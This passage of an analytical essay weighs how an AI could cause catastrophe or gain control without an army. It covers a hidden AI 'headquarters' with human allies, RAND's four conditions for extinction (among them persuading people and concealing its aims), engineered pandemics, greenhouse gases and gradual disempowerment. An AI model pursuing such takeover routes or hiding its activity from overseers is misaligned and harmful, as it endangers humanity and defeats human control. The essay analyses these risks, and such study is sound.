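Such a build-up would be hard to hide today because creating a military force takes many people a long time. Forethought worries that AI could eventually design and make weapons so fast, and with so few people, that nobody would notice until it was too late. Karnofsky describes a "headquarters" where AIs could run their servers and factories, perhaps on land that human allies had bought. Even the servers would leave traces, since a hundred thousand AI chips using a kilowatt each would draw 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. The electricity company would know it had a very large customer but might not know it was an AI.

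Governments could bomb or disconnect such a site if they found it in time. Karnofsky replies that the site's purpose might remain unclear until it was strong enough to inflict serious losses on an attacker, as many small countries are today. That is possible, but the AI would first have to go through a long period with enough equipment to attract suspicion and too little to defend itself.

### Routes that need no army

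Some routes to catastrophe do not depend on troops. In 2025 a three-person RAND team led by Michael Vermeer studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer explains the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed.

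The team concluded that causing human extinction would be very hard but not impossible. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. The team considered engineered pandemics a plausible threat, though an AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. An AI could also make the planet uninhabitable by producing extremely powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale, if it kept production going despite international monitoring.

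None of these scenarios contains a battle, so the military record is a poor guide to them. But they do not let an AI succeed by hacking alone either. Vermeer's team found that it would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
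- the ability to keep going without people.

The team thought that an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. The second and fourth serve much the same purpose as a military force and the means to hold what it gains. An AI that depended on people to run its power stations would have a strong reason not to kill them, at least until robots could replace them. The sceptical argument therefore gives some reason, even here, to think that hacking is not enough, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would need soldiers.

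An AI could also gain control without attacking anyone. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects that humanity could lose control either in a sudden event or through "gradual disempowerment". In the gradual case, companies and governments hand over one decision after another because AI makes them faster or cheaper, so there is no attack for a cyber operation to support. A slow process gives people more time to object, but there may never be an obvious moment to do so, and those who refuse to hand over decisions may lose business or wars to those who agree.

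Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to asking what an AI would need. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people cannot predict how a far more intelligent opponent would win, just as a chess player who expects to lose to a strong program cannot predict its moves. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects human extinction if researchers build such an AI with anything like today's methods (MIRI).

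The comparison with chess is imperfect because both players start with the same pieces. A much better player can still lose if he starts with only a king. How large a disadvantage an AI's intelligence can overcome depends on how long it has to gather resources before anyone tries to stop it, and on how much people give it during that time. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Past military operations cannot be used to determine them either, because all the attackers were human and most already had an army.
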